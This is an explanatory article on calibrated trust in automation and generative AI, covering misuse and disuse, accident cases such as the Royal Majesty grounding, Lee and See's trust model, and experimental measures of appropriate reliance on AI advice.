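# Calibrated trust and reliance on generative AI: misuse, disuse and whether self-reported trust can measure them

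## What do trust, reliance, misuse and disuse mean?

Calibrated trust is a concept from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. A person's trust in a machine is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. The concept grew out of work on autopilots, alarms and industrial controllers. Researchers repeatedly found crews who followed a faulty system into an accident, and operators who ignored or switched off a system that would have helped them. The usual explanation is that the crews trusted their systems too much and the operators trusted theirs too little.

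Researchers now apply the same account to generative AI, meaning systems such as chatbots and image generators that produce text, pictures or other content on request. The account may not fit, for two reasons. Many studies measure trust by asking people how much they trust a system, and their answers may not predict how they use its output. Also, much of what people want from generative AI, such as a short story, has no single correct version against which to judge whether someone's trust is too high or too low. A few terms, most of them older than chatbots, make these problems easier to discuss.

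### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The terms use, misuse, disuse and abuse come from *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley's review of research on how people deal with automated systems. Use is a neutral term for an operator's choice to switch the automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which shows up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that could have helped. Abuse happens before any operator touches the system, when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with it.

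In *Trust in automation* (2004), the engineers Lee and See describe misuse as something people do inadvertently when they violate an assumption the automation depends on and keep relying on it. Writers on AI often use the word differently, for deliberate harm such as fraud.

In a standard example, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 and ran aground the following night on a shoal east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers believed it to be. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). About 52 minutes out of port, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose. The receiver lost the satellite signal and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates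 a position from speed and heading and ignores wind and current. The receiver signalled the change with a one-second series of chirps and the letters SOL and DR on a display three inches high. The autopilot was not programmed to detect the switch, so it kept steering by the estimated positions while wind and sea pushed the ship steadily off its track.

The officers checked their position every hour by plotting it on a chart, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver. They also counted on an alarm that would sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. Both were now calculated from the same speed and compass readings, so they could not differ, and the alarm stayed silent. An independent radio navigation system on the bridge was working, but nobody deliberately compared its readings with the GPS. On the last evening the lookouts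 reported red lights not normally visible from the traffic lane, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He had also told the captain that he had seen a buoy when he had not. He testified that he did this because the GPS showed the ship on track.

The NTSB listed the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge among the probable causes, along with poor training and deficient design. It also observed that the GPS had worked reliably for three and a half years, which may have led the officers to conclude that they no longer needed a second source of position. Their trust was reasonable while the receiver had a satellite signal, but the receiver no longer had one an hour into the voyage.

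Parasuraman and Riley found that disuse commonly begins with false alarms. These are hard to avoid when the danger is rare. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of real hazards and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of safe checks, and one check in a thousand involves a real hazard. Over 100,000 checks, it will sound for 99 of the 100 hazards and for 999 of the 99,900 safe cases. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, about 9 per cent, are real, even though the detector is a good one. Operators who learn from experience to stop responding to every alarm will eventually ignore a real one.

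People sometimes silence a warning. Before a 1987 train collision at Chase, Maryland, that killed 16 people, someone had muted a warning whistle in the cab of a freight locomotive. The NTSB's report, *Rear-End Collision of Amtrak Passenger Train 94* (1988), counted the muting as a contributing factor but put the engineer's impairment by marijuana first.

More often, people stop noticing alarms without deciding to ignore them. On 22 June 2009 a Washington Metro train hit another that had stopped on a stretch of track where the train-detection circuit had failed. Communications of the ACM reported nine dead and 80 injured. For five days the circuit had missed almost every train that passed over it. The control centre's software raised alarms about such faults, but it raised about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week across the network. Metro had classed them as minor, so the software acknowledged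 and deleted any that a controller left alone for 60 seconds. The NTSB, which investigated the crash, judged that the number of alarms "would have thoroughly desensitized" the controllers. It did not hold them responsible, because it concluded that nobody could have expected them to foresee the collision given the software's design.

The Metro case therefore involves abuse as well as disuse, which makes it more instructive. Controllers may well have stopped attending to the alarms, but the organisation had already arranged for them to disappear without anyone attending to them. Parasuraman and Riley allow for this, writing that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. An earlier accident on the same Metro line, which the NTSB described in a *Safety Recommendation* (1996) to Metro's general manager, shows abuse more directly. In January 1996, a train failed to stop at its final station, ran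 on into the yard and struck an empty train, killing the operator. Management's policy of refusing operators manual control in bad weather had contributed to the collision.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Misuse and disuse describe what people do with a machine. Researchers usually explain this behaviour in terms of trust, which Lee and See define as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation involves uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a person or a machine. Someone who already knows the outcome, or has nothing to lose by it, doesn't need to trust the agent. Reliance is the behaviour of using the system or acting on its output. Trustworthiness is how well the system actually serves the person's goal. Aboard the *Royal Majesty*, the system stopped being trustworthy within the first hour, but the officers continued to trust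 it and rely on it as much as before.

The same separation is possible with a chatbot. For example, a tenant who wants to move out might ask a chatbot how much notice the local rules require and be told thirty days. She thinks the chatbot is fairly dependable on such matters, so she gives her landlord thirty days' written notice. The chatbot's answer is correct.

Her reliance would be misuse if the city had raised the notice period to sixty days last month and the chatbot's information were older than that. She would read the same answer, have the same opinion of the chatbot and send the same letter. Only the chatbot's trustworthiness would differ, and she couldn't tell that from the answer.

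Trust can also change while everything else stays the same. In this version the rule is still thirty days, but that morning a friend told her about a chatbot that had invented a court case, and she now trusts chatbots less. She sends the letter anyway, because it has to go out tonight and every office she might call is closed. A questionnaire would record the drop in her trust, but an observer counting letters would record no difference.

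Reliance can also change while trust stays the same. Suppose her opinion of the chatbot is as high as it was at the start, and its answer is still right, but a neighbour who works for a tenants' association offers to look the rule up. She waits for the neighbour instead of using the chatbot's answer. She does this because checking has become easy, not because she distrusts the chatbot. Lee and See allow for such cases. They argue that trust guides reliance without fully determining it, because time pressure, workload, the effort of using a system and confidence in one's own ability also affect whether people rely on it.

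Some researchers use "trust" to mean an intention rather than an attitude. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), writing about trust between people in organisations, define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Lee and See acknowledge that this is the most widely used and accepted definition, but do not adopt it. They borrow a sequence from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit. They argue that trust should stay at the attitude stage, because otherwise its effect gets mixed up with the effects of everything that enters later. Separating trust from reliance also lets experiments test whether people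 rely on the machines they trust, which would be true by definition if trusting a machine simply meant relying on it.

*Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) reconciles the two definitions by treating the attitude in Lee and See's definition as perceived trustworthiness, which a person weighs against perceived risk before becoming willing or unwilling to depend on the system. In the paper's example, a driver says she trusts her navigation system to find the best route in rush hour, then stays on her usual road. The two definitions describe the same facts differently. Under Lee and See's definition, she may trust the system but choose not to rely on it. Under Mayer and colleagues' definition, she does not trust it for this journey if she was never willing to follow the suggested route.

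The difference still matters when interpreting research, because two studies can both report on "trust in AI" when one measured people's opinion of the system and the other measured their readiness to act on it. Wisniewski and colleagues also point out that people can rely on a system too much even when their trust in it is accurate. For example, a driver may judge her navigation system quite accurately and still follow it when she should not, because she underrates her own knowledge of the roads.

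### Complying with an alarm and relying on its silence

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Meyer calls the response to a sounding alarm compliance, meaning that the operator stops and deals with the reported hazard. He uses reliance only for the response to silence, when the operator carries on with other work, assuming the alarm would have sounded if anything were wrong. This is narrower than Lee and See's "reliance", which would cover both responses. The distinction first appeared in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), as a tentative interpretation of experimental results. That paper treated compliance and reliance as two possible dimensions of users' trust, which is an attitude, whereas the 2004 paper treats them as forms of behaviour.

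A Metro controller who did not act on a track alarm failed to comply. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* received no alarm and wrongly relied on that silence as evidence that the ship's position was correct. One would expect false alarms to reduce compliance and missed hazards to reduce reliance on silence. Designers can seldom reduce both faults by adjusting the threshold alone, because a more sensitive setting misses fewer hazards but gives more false alarms. In safety-critical work they generally prefer the sensitive setting. A single score for "trust in the alarm" would not show whether compliance or reliance had changed.

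### Text and image generators

An alarm or an autopilot does one job repeatedly, so its users have a chance to learn how good it is. A text or image generator takes whatever request a person types. The same chatbot may draft a condolence letter and calculate a tax bill, and its performance on one is a poor guide to its performance on the other. Quality can also vary within a single answer, where a made-up reference may appear among sound sentences. Because the faulty parts are as polished as the rest, in pictures as well as text, polish is little help in judging quality. Often nothing signals an error, so the absence of a caveat is not a reliable sign of accuracy. Reliance also comes in more degrees. Lee and See wrote about engaging and disengaging automation, but acknowledged that this simplified a more graded process. That simplification fits generated text less well, since a person can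 paste it whole, rewrite half of it or keep only one idea. When the request is for a story or a poster, there may be no correct answer to compare the output with.

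## How is calibrated trust supposed to lead to the right amount of reliance?

Few users can predict everything a complex machine will do, so they need a quicker way to decide when to rely on it. Lee and See argue that trust gives them one. If people's trust matches what the machine can do, and their reliance mostly follows their trust, then their reliance should be about right. Lee and See's model breaks this argument into steps, any of which can fail.

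### From information to reliance and back

Suppose an operator in a dairy can run a milk pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. She learns about the controller from its past behavior, its display, what she has read and what her colleagues tell her. From this she forms beliefs, for instance that the controller keeps the flow steady but reacts slowly to changes in temperature. Her trust is her overall evaluation of the controller based on those beliefs. Lee and See describe it as partly a feeling, not just an estimate of how often the controller will be right.

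Her trust then affects whether she intends to use the controller, but so do her workload, the effort of engaging it, her confidence in her own skill and how much is at risk. She may also hand over the pump out of curiosity, accepting worse results for a while to learn how the controller behaves. Even if she firmly intends to use it, she may not have time to switch it on, or she may set it up wrongly.

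Her choice affects what she learns next, so Lee and See draw the process as a closed loop. If she uses the controller, she can watch it work and revise her beliefs. If she runs the pump by hand, she may not see what the controller would have done, so her distrust can persist. A small initial difference in trust can therefore grow. If two operators start with almost the same opinion of the controller but only one tries it on the first day, that operator may come to trust it while the other never uses it.

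High trust can also reduce the information people get about a machine, because they monitor it less. Lee and See review experiments in which people doing several tasks missed failures of a highly reliable system, while people who only had to monitor the automation caught almost all of them. Experienced pilots also missed failures. In a flight simulation, returning the monitoring to participants for ten minutes substantially improved their detection of later failures.

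Monitoring a machine less often isn't always a mistake, though. Monitoring takes attention away from other work, and Lee and See cite the psychologist Neville Moray's argument that operators may be sensibly weighing that loss against the chance of a failure. On that view, someone can miss a fault without having trusted the machine too much.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the relevant information into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and how reliably it has done it. Process is how the system works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether they intended it to be used this way. The dairy operator might trust the controller because it has kept the flow steady for a month, because she understands the rule it uses to adjust the pump, or because the manufacturer designed it for this kind of plant.

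People also reason from one kind of information to another. If the operator knows the controller's rule, she can predict what it will do at a flow rate she has never tried. A good record gives her some reason to think the rule is sound, but this inference is weaker because the record may cover only easy conditions. Lee and See expect trust based on only one kind of information to be fragile. They draw on studies of trust between people, in which trust based on understanding someone's motives survives setbacks better than trust based on reliability alone.

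In an experiment by Muir and Moray, which Lee and See discuss, faith in the machine mattered first, then its dependability, then its predictability, although one might expect people to judge a system's performance before developing confidence in its purpose. Lee and See attribute the early role of faith to new operators often having read what a machine is for before seeing it work. Jieun Lee (not the co-author of the 2004 model) failed to reproduce the sequence in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), which repeated the experiment with twelve male students and a newly programmed milk plant, and later with engineering students. Dependability was generally the best predictor of trust throughout. This result counts against a fixed progression from faith to predictability, but Lee and See had already rejected fixed stages and argued that trust develops according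 to whatever information people have.

Trust also depends on how people process the information. They may reason analytically about evidence and likely outcomes, as a user would by testing a tax chatbot on last year's return. They may judge by analogy, putting the machine in a familiar category or going by its reputation. Such a user might trust the chatbot because it comes from a well-known accountancy firm. Or they may respond emotionally, for example with unease when the machine does something unexpected, and might stop trusting the chatbot after one answer that felt evasive.

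Lee and See think that the emotional route has the most influence and that feelings affect reasoning more than the reverse. Much of their evidence is indirect. In one gambling experiment, healthy participants began to avoid risky choices before they consciously recognised them as risky. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex lacked the normal emotional response and played much worse. This supports a role for emotion in decisions under risk, but the participants were not deciding whether to trust a machine.

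More direct evidence shows that trust can change for reasons unrelated to what a system can do. People respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but in one experiment Lee and See describe, gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted the slowdown. In another study, readers found a research article more trustworthy when it included a formal photograph of its author. Pilots were more inclined to follow a system's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. A designer could therefore raise trust without improving the system, which is why Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust, "not greater trust".

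### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe in three ways how well trust fits a system. The illustrative cases below use numbers to make the three easier to tell apart. For simplicity, they treat trust as the percentage of answers a person expects a system to get right.

Trust is calibrated when it matches a system's trustworthiness. If a translation program gets 70 per cent of sentences right, a user who expects 90 per cent trusts it too much, which Lee and See call overtrust. A user who expects 50 per cent trusts it too little, which they call distrust.

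Resolution is how sharply her trust differs between better and worse systems. Suppose three translation programs get 50, 70 and 90 per cent of sentences right, and she expects 68, 70 and 72 per cent. Her average expectation of 70 per cent matches their true average. But her expectations span only 4 points while the programs' accuracy spans 40, so she has little reason to avoid the worst program or pay extra for the best.

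Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. Suppose a program is right 95 per cent of the time on spelling, 90 per cent on grammar and 40 per cent on legal references. A user who thinks of it as "75 per cent reliable", its average over the three, trusts it 20 points too little on spelling, 15 points too little on grammar and 35 points too much on legal references. In Lee and See's terms, her trust has low functional specificity.

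Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in a system's reliability over time. Imagine a forecasting tool that is right 95 per cent of the time on nine days out of ten, but only 45 per cent on the tenth, when its data feed fails. Its long-run accuracy is 90 per cent. Someone who trusts it at 90 per cent every day is nearly correct on the nine good days and 45 points too trusting on the bad one. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* made this kind of mistake when they trusted the GPS receiver because of its long record.

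A single rating of trust in a system cannot reveal low specificity, because it uses one number for everything the system does. The problem is worse for a chatbot than for a pump controller, because a chatbot has many more functions and no clear boundaries between them.

### The pasteurisation experiments

Much of the experimental evidence behind the model comes from simulated pasteurisation plants. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) describes an orange-juice version in which operators managed two pumps and a heater. They tried to produce as much juice as possible without burning it or having to send it through again, and they could switch between automatic and manual control at any time. The experimenters introduced faults into either the automatic or the manual control and recorded what the operators did.

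In two experiments of this kind, published in 1996, Muir and Moray found that operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust significantly, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component or other systems. Operators can therefore direct their distrust quite precisely, at least when a plant has visibly separate parts. The operators also tended to use the automation they trusted and monitor it less.

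John Lee, who later wrote with See, examined operators' confidence in their own manual control as well as their trust in automation in his doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992). In its four experiments, operators ran a simulated plant with three automatic controllers and repeatedly rated their trust and self-confidence. They tended to use automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and to take over when the reverse was true.

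A statistical model that followed these ratings over time accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in use of the controllers. Those figures do not reflect trust alone, because the model also included each operator's standing bias towards automatic or manual control and, as Gao and Lee note, took account of the operator's previous use of automation.

Operators rarely divided their time evenly between the two modes. Gao and Lee found the same all-or-nothing pattern in a later experiment with 24 people, and their computer simulation reproduced it. The chance that a simulated operator used automatic control followed an S-shaped curve in x, the difference between trust and self-confidence:

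percentage choosing automatic control = 100 / (1 + e^(−5.13(x + 0.09)))

When trust and self-confidence are equal, about 61 per cent of simulated operators would choose automatic control, which reflects a small bias towards it. On scales running roughly from 0 to 1, the figure is about 95 per cent if trust is half a point higher than self-confidence, and about 11 per cent if it is half a point lower. A modest change in trust can therefore change behaviour a great deal when trust and self-confidence are close, but the same change makes almost no difference when they are far apart.

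Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, found that operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic control when disturbances impaired their manual control, even when persisting led to a catastrophic failure. This seems to conflict with the idea that people compare trust with self-confidence, since failing at manual control should lower self-confidence, but it may not lower it by much. In the orange-juice data that Gao and Lee analysed, self-confidence fell only slightly when manual control developed faults, and rose considerably when operators took over from faulty automation.

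Lee and See describe similar effects outside the plant. Errors by a navigation aid reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where they were confident of finding their own way. In another study, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system, even though its performance was modelled on their own behaviour and was exactly as good as theirs.

Operators' trust also depends on the kind of fault. A small fault with unpredictable effects can damage trust more than a large but constant error, because people can learn to correct for the constant one. Timing matters too, as people trust a system less if it starts out unreliable and improves than if it starts well and declines. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) cites research showing that failures lower trust much more than successes raise it. For example, if each success added 1 point of trust and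 each failure removed 10, a user would have 1 point less than she started with after nine successes and one failure. Whether that drop is unreasonable depends partly on how much the failure harmed her.

### Why distrust can outlast a fault

Gao and Lee turned the loop of belief, trust and reliance into equations. An operator's preference for automation is her trust minus her self-confidence, and she changes mode only when that difference passes a certain margin. Her belief about the automation changes in one of two ways. When she can observe it, the belief moves towards its true capability:

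new belief = old belief + (1/b₁) × (true capability − old belief)

The number b₁ is larger when the display is harder to read, so the belief moves more slowly. When she cannot observe the automation, the belief drifts back towards her original opinion:

new belief = old belief + (1/b₀) × (original belief − old belief)

True capability does not appear in the second equation, so the automation can improve without changing her belief. Trust lags behind belief. In Gao and Lee's main simulations, each new value of trust was the average of the previous value and the current belief, plus random variation.

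Suppose a controller has just recovered from a fault and now has a capability of 0.9. The operator has switched to manual control, and her belief and trust are both 0.4, while her self-confidence stays at 0.6. She will go back to automatic control if her trust exceeds her self-confidence by more than 0.1, that is, if it rises above 0.7. These numbers are illustrative and leave out the random variation.

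If she can watch the controller while working by hand, and b₁ is 2, her belief rises to 0.65, then 0.78, then 0.84. Her trust follows, rising to 0.53, 0.65 and 0.74, so she returns to automatic control at the third step. If she cannot watch it, and her original belief was 0.6, her belief drifts slowly from 0.4 back towards 0.6 and can go no higher, so she would stay on manual control indefinitely, even if the controller were now perfect.

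Some machines let an operator watch the automation without relying on it, and others don't. An air-traffic controller can see how the radar is working without accepting its information, whereas people can judge a photocopier's automatic sorter only by using it. In Gao and Lee's simulations, operators returned more readily to automation that had recovered when they could observe it without using it. Gao and Lee suggest that this may explain why trust recovered quickly in some experiments but never fully recovered in one where the automation controlled a pump.

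The equations account for 74 to 79 per cent of the variation in reliance across four experimental conditions. But Gao and Lee chose some of the settings by searching for values that fitted the data, and they acknowledge that a good fit is not a sufficient test of the equations. They also had to assume that a single number can represent the automation's capability, which they think is unlikely to work for complex systems.

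A chatbot is more like the photocopier than the radar. Someone who gave up on one after it invented a reference won't learn from her own experience that later versions have improved. She may still hear about this from colleagues or the news, and Lee and See include reputation and gossip among the sources of belief. But what she hears may overstate or understate the improvement, and it may concern tasks unlike hers.

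### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

Lee and See's model describes one person's dealings with one system. Hoff and Bashir (2015), who reviewed studies published between 2002 and 2013, looked more closely at why people differ in how much they trust the same machine. In Jieun Lee's summary, they divide trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which may vary with culture, age, gender and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, including workload and perceived risk, and on the person's mood and self-confidence at the time. Learned trust comes from what a person already knows about the system, such as its reputation or their experience of similar products, and from what they find out by using it.

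Two nurses might start using the same program to summarise patient records. One is generally wary of machines, and the other has used a similar program at a previous hospital. The difference in their trust on the first morning is partly dispositional and partly learned. If the first nurse trusts the program more on a quiet afternoon than on a crowded night shift, although it works equally well on both, the change is situational. A researcher who asked each nurse for a single trust rating could not tell these sources of trust apart.

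People who generally trust machines are not necessarily careless with them. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, participants who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 per cent of failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest, only as a possibility for further study, that more trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

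In Hoff and Bashir's account, self-confidence helps to determine situational trust, whereas Lee and See treat it as a separate attitude that combines with trust to form an intention. If an operator becomes more confident in her manual skills and switches the controller off, she may now trust it less under Hoff and Bashir's scheme. Under Lee and See's model, her trust may be unchanged, and only the balance between trust and self-confidence has shifted. The plant experiments support treating the two as separate, at least in measurement. Lee and See report an analysis in which operators' trust was specific to each controller and independent of their self-confidence.

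Hoff and Bashir also expect the strength of the link between trust and reliance to depend on how complex the automation is, how new the situation is, how well people can compare the machine's performance with their own and how free they are to choose. For example, an employee whose manager requires her to use a system will use it whether or not she trusts it. Lee and See likewise expect trust to matter most when uncertainty and complexity make it impractical to evaluate every option.

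### When does reliance pay?

Whether someone should rely on a system depends on how good the system is, how serious errors would be, and what the alternative is. Gao and Lee mention an analysis by Sheridan and Parasuraman that uses expected values to decide whether a person or a machine should handle a failure-detection task. They point out that it identifies the best choice, not how people actually choose. The same method shows what calibrated trust can and cannot achieve.

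Suppose a person answers a series of questions. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 20. Working alone, she is right 70 per cent of the time, and her effort on each question counts as a loss of 2 points. Her average score per question is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 − 2, or −1. If she accepts an AI's answers without checking them, and the AI is right with probability p, her average is 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20. That is better than −1 only if p is above 63.3 per cent. The AI can therefore be slightly less accurate than she is and still be worth using, because it saves her the effort.

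Suppose a user believes that the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, but it is right only 60 per cent of the time. He expects to gain 4 points per question by relying on it, but averages −2, which is 1 point worse than working alone. This overreliance is misuse. Another user believes that the AI is right 50 per cent of the time, but it is right 90 per cent of the time. She works alone and averages −1, when she would have averaged 7 by relying on the AI. This is disuse, and it lowers her score by 8 points per question.

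A larger error in trust does not always do more harm. Someone who believes that the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, when it is actually right 70 per cent of the time, overtrusts it by 25 points, more than the first user did. Yet he is right to rely on it, since doing so earns him 1 point per question and working alone would lose him 1. Poor calibration changes the decision only when the AI's believed and actual accuracy fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

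Good calibration does not guarantee the right decision either. Suppose a user correctly believes that the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, but thinks she is right 90 per cent of the time when the true figure is 70 per cent. She expects 5 points per question from working alone and 4 from using the AI, so she works alone and gets −1 on average. Her trust in the AI is calibrated, but she still disuses it because she overrates herself. This is one example of Lee and See's argument that trust guides reliance but does not determine it.

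People can often check an answer before accepting it, which gives these users a third option. Suppose that a check takes 3 points off the score and always shows whether the AI is right, and that the person works the answer out alone whenever the AI is wrong. If she is still right 70 per cent of the time on those questions, she averages 11p − 4 points per question. The user who believed 80 per cent would now prefer checking to accepting the answers unchecked, and would average 2.6 points instead of −2. The user who believed 50 per cent would prefer checking to working alone, and would average 5.9 instead of −1. Repeated checks would also show both users how often the AI is right, so they could correct their trust.

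## How can researchers tell whether reliance on an AI output was appropriate?

The calculations above used assumed values for how often the AI was right and how often the user would have been right alone, but researchers have to find out both. Suppose a doctor reads a scan with an AI's suggested diagnosis beside it and gives the same diagnosis. She may have followed the AI, or she may have reached the diagnosis herself and barely looked at the suggestion. Her report is the same either way, so it doesn't show whether she relied on the AI.

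### Asking people to answer twice

Researchers usually avoid this problem with the judge-advisor design, which comes from the study of advice between people. The participant is the judge, who makes the decision, and the AI is the advisor. The participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice and then answers again. The questions have known answers, so researchers can tell in each trial whether the first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer were each correct.

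Two simple measures leave aside who was right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines them as fractions:

agreement rate = final answers that match the AI's / all answers

switch rate = first answers changed to the AI's / all first answers that differed from the AI's

People can agree with an AI often without relying on it much. Suppose two people each answer 100 questions, then see the AI's answers and can change their own, and both end up agreeing with the AI on 85. The first person agreed with the AI on 80 questions before seeing its answers and switched on 5 of the other 20, a switch rate of 25 per cent. The second agreed on only 50 at first and switched on 35 of the other 50, a switch rate of 70 per cent.

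When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Weight of advice measures how far they move:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone values a house at £200,000, sees an AI's estimate of £300,000 and settles on £250,000, the weight given to the AI's estimate is 0.5. It would be 0 if they had ignored the estimate and 1 if they had adopted it.

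In the simplest measures, over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that a person accepts, and under-reliance is the share of its right answers that the person rejects. Researchers can calculate both from final answers alone. However, these measures count a person as over-relying on the AI even if they would have made the same mistake without it.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

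Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, avoid this by counting only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first and one of them was right. They propose two measures, one for each way this can happen:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = correct switches / cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct refusals to switch / cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong

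They leave out cases where the person's first answer matches the AI's advice, for two reasons. If she keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. If she changes it, even though the AI has just confirmed it, it is doubtful whether that counts as reliance on either.

Suppose Ana and Ben each disagree with an AI on 100 questions. The AI is right on 60 of them, and Ana and Ben are right on the other 40.

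| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the AI is right (of 60) | 45 | 60 |
| Switches when the AI is wrong (of 40) | 24 | 9 |
| Switch rate | 69% | 69% |
| RAIR | 75% | 100% |
| RSR | 40% | 77.5% |
| Right final answers (of 100) | 61 | 91 |

The switch rate doesn't show that Ben uses the advice far better than Ana. If Ana had accepted every AI answer, she would have got 60 right, so her deliberation gained her one extra right answer.

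Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers picked 16 reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Without explanations, RAIR was 29.6 per cent and RSR was 71.9 per cent, so participants mostly stuck to their first answers whether or not they should have. Another group also saw explanations, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. Their RAIR was 38.9 per cent and their RSR was 69.5 per cent.

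Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlighting did more than make people follow the AI more often, because RAIR rose significantly (p = 0.05) and RSR did not fall significantly. But the standard errors were about 3 points in each group, so the data cannot rule out a fall in RSR about as large as the rise in RAIR. Each participant's scores were also based on few cases. Someone who got 55 per cent of first answers right, roughly the average, and did equally well on both halves of the set would have had only about four cases for each measure.

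*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern but cautions against taking it as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, not a significant difference. The effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. When an AI is right more often than not, people can improve their overall score just by following it more.

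### Three views of the same behaviour

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) sorts researchers' definitions into three views. The traditional view compares only the advice with the final answer. The appropriateness view is Schemmer and colleagues' approach. Under the dominance view, from Cabitza and colleagues, researchers assess whether the technology's influence on a person helped or harmed the decision. The person, the AI and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible cases.

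| First answer | AI | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
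| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

Switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one counts as appropriate reliance under the traditional view but as "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view. Studies that use the same label may also calculate it with different denominators. The over-reliance formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides harmful switches by all initial disagreements, which gives Ana a rate of 24 per cent, whereas dividing by the 40 cases where the AI was wrong gives her 60 per cent. The appendix also inverts the formula for weight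 of advice, putting the distance to the advice in the numerator.

From 729 search results, Raees and Papangelis selected 22 experiments, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. Ten took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. The studies most often measured accuracy (16 studies), over-reliance (13) and RAIR (10). Only eight measured under-reliance. In 20 of the 22, people answered before seeing the advice. These counts probably overstate how carefully the wider field measures reliance, because the review excluded studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching.

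The experiments also share features that limit what they can show about generative AI. Twenty used crowd workers or other lay participants, and seven used a simulated AI. In nearly all the tasks, people chose among fixed options, such as approving or refusing a loan. Raees and Papangelis point out that generative AI output often has no fixed right answer and may need different measures.

### Relying too often, or on the wrong answers

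Researchers can learn little about how well people judged an AI's advice from their accuracy alone or from how often they followed it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show this with ten yes-or-no decisions and an AI that is right on seven. A person who follows the AI on seven decisions and overrides it on three gets all ten right if her overrides fall on the AI's three mistakes, but only four right if they all fall on correct advice. Following the AI 70 per cent of the time can therefore result in 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent accuracy. Someone who followed it at the same rate but could not tell good advice from bad would average 58 per cent.

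Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use statistical decision theory to separate following the AI at the wrong rate from following it on the wrong occasions. They compare a person's score with three others:

- The baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following one's own first answer, whichever is better.
- The benchmark is the score of an ideally rational person who sees the same information and chooses between the two answers case by case.
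- The constrained benchmark is the score of that same ideal person when forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.

The gap between baseline and benchmark is the most that anyone could gain by combining the two sets of answers. Guo and colleagues express both kinds of loss as a share of it:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

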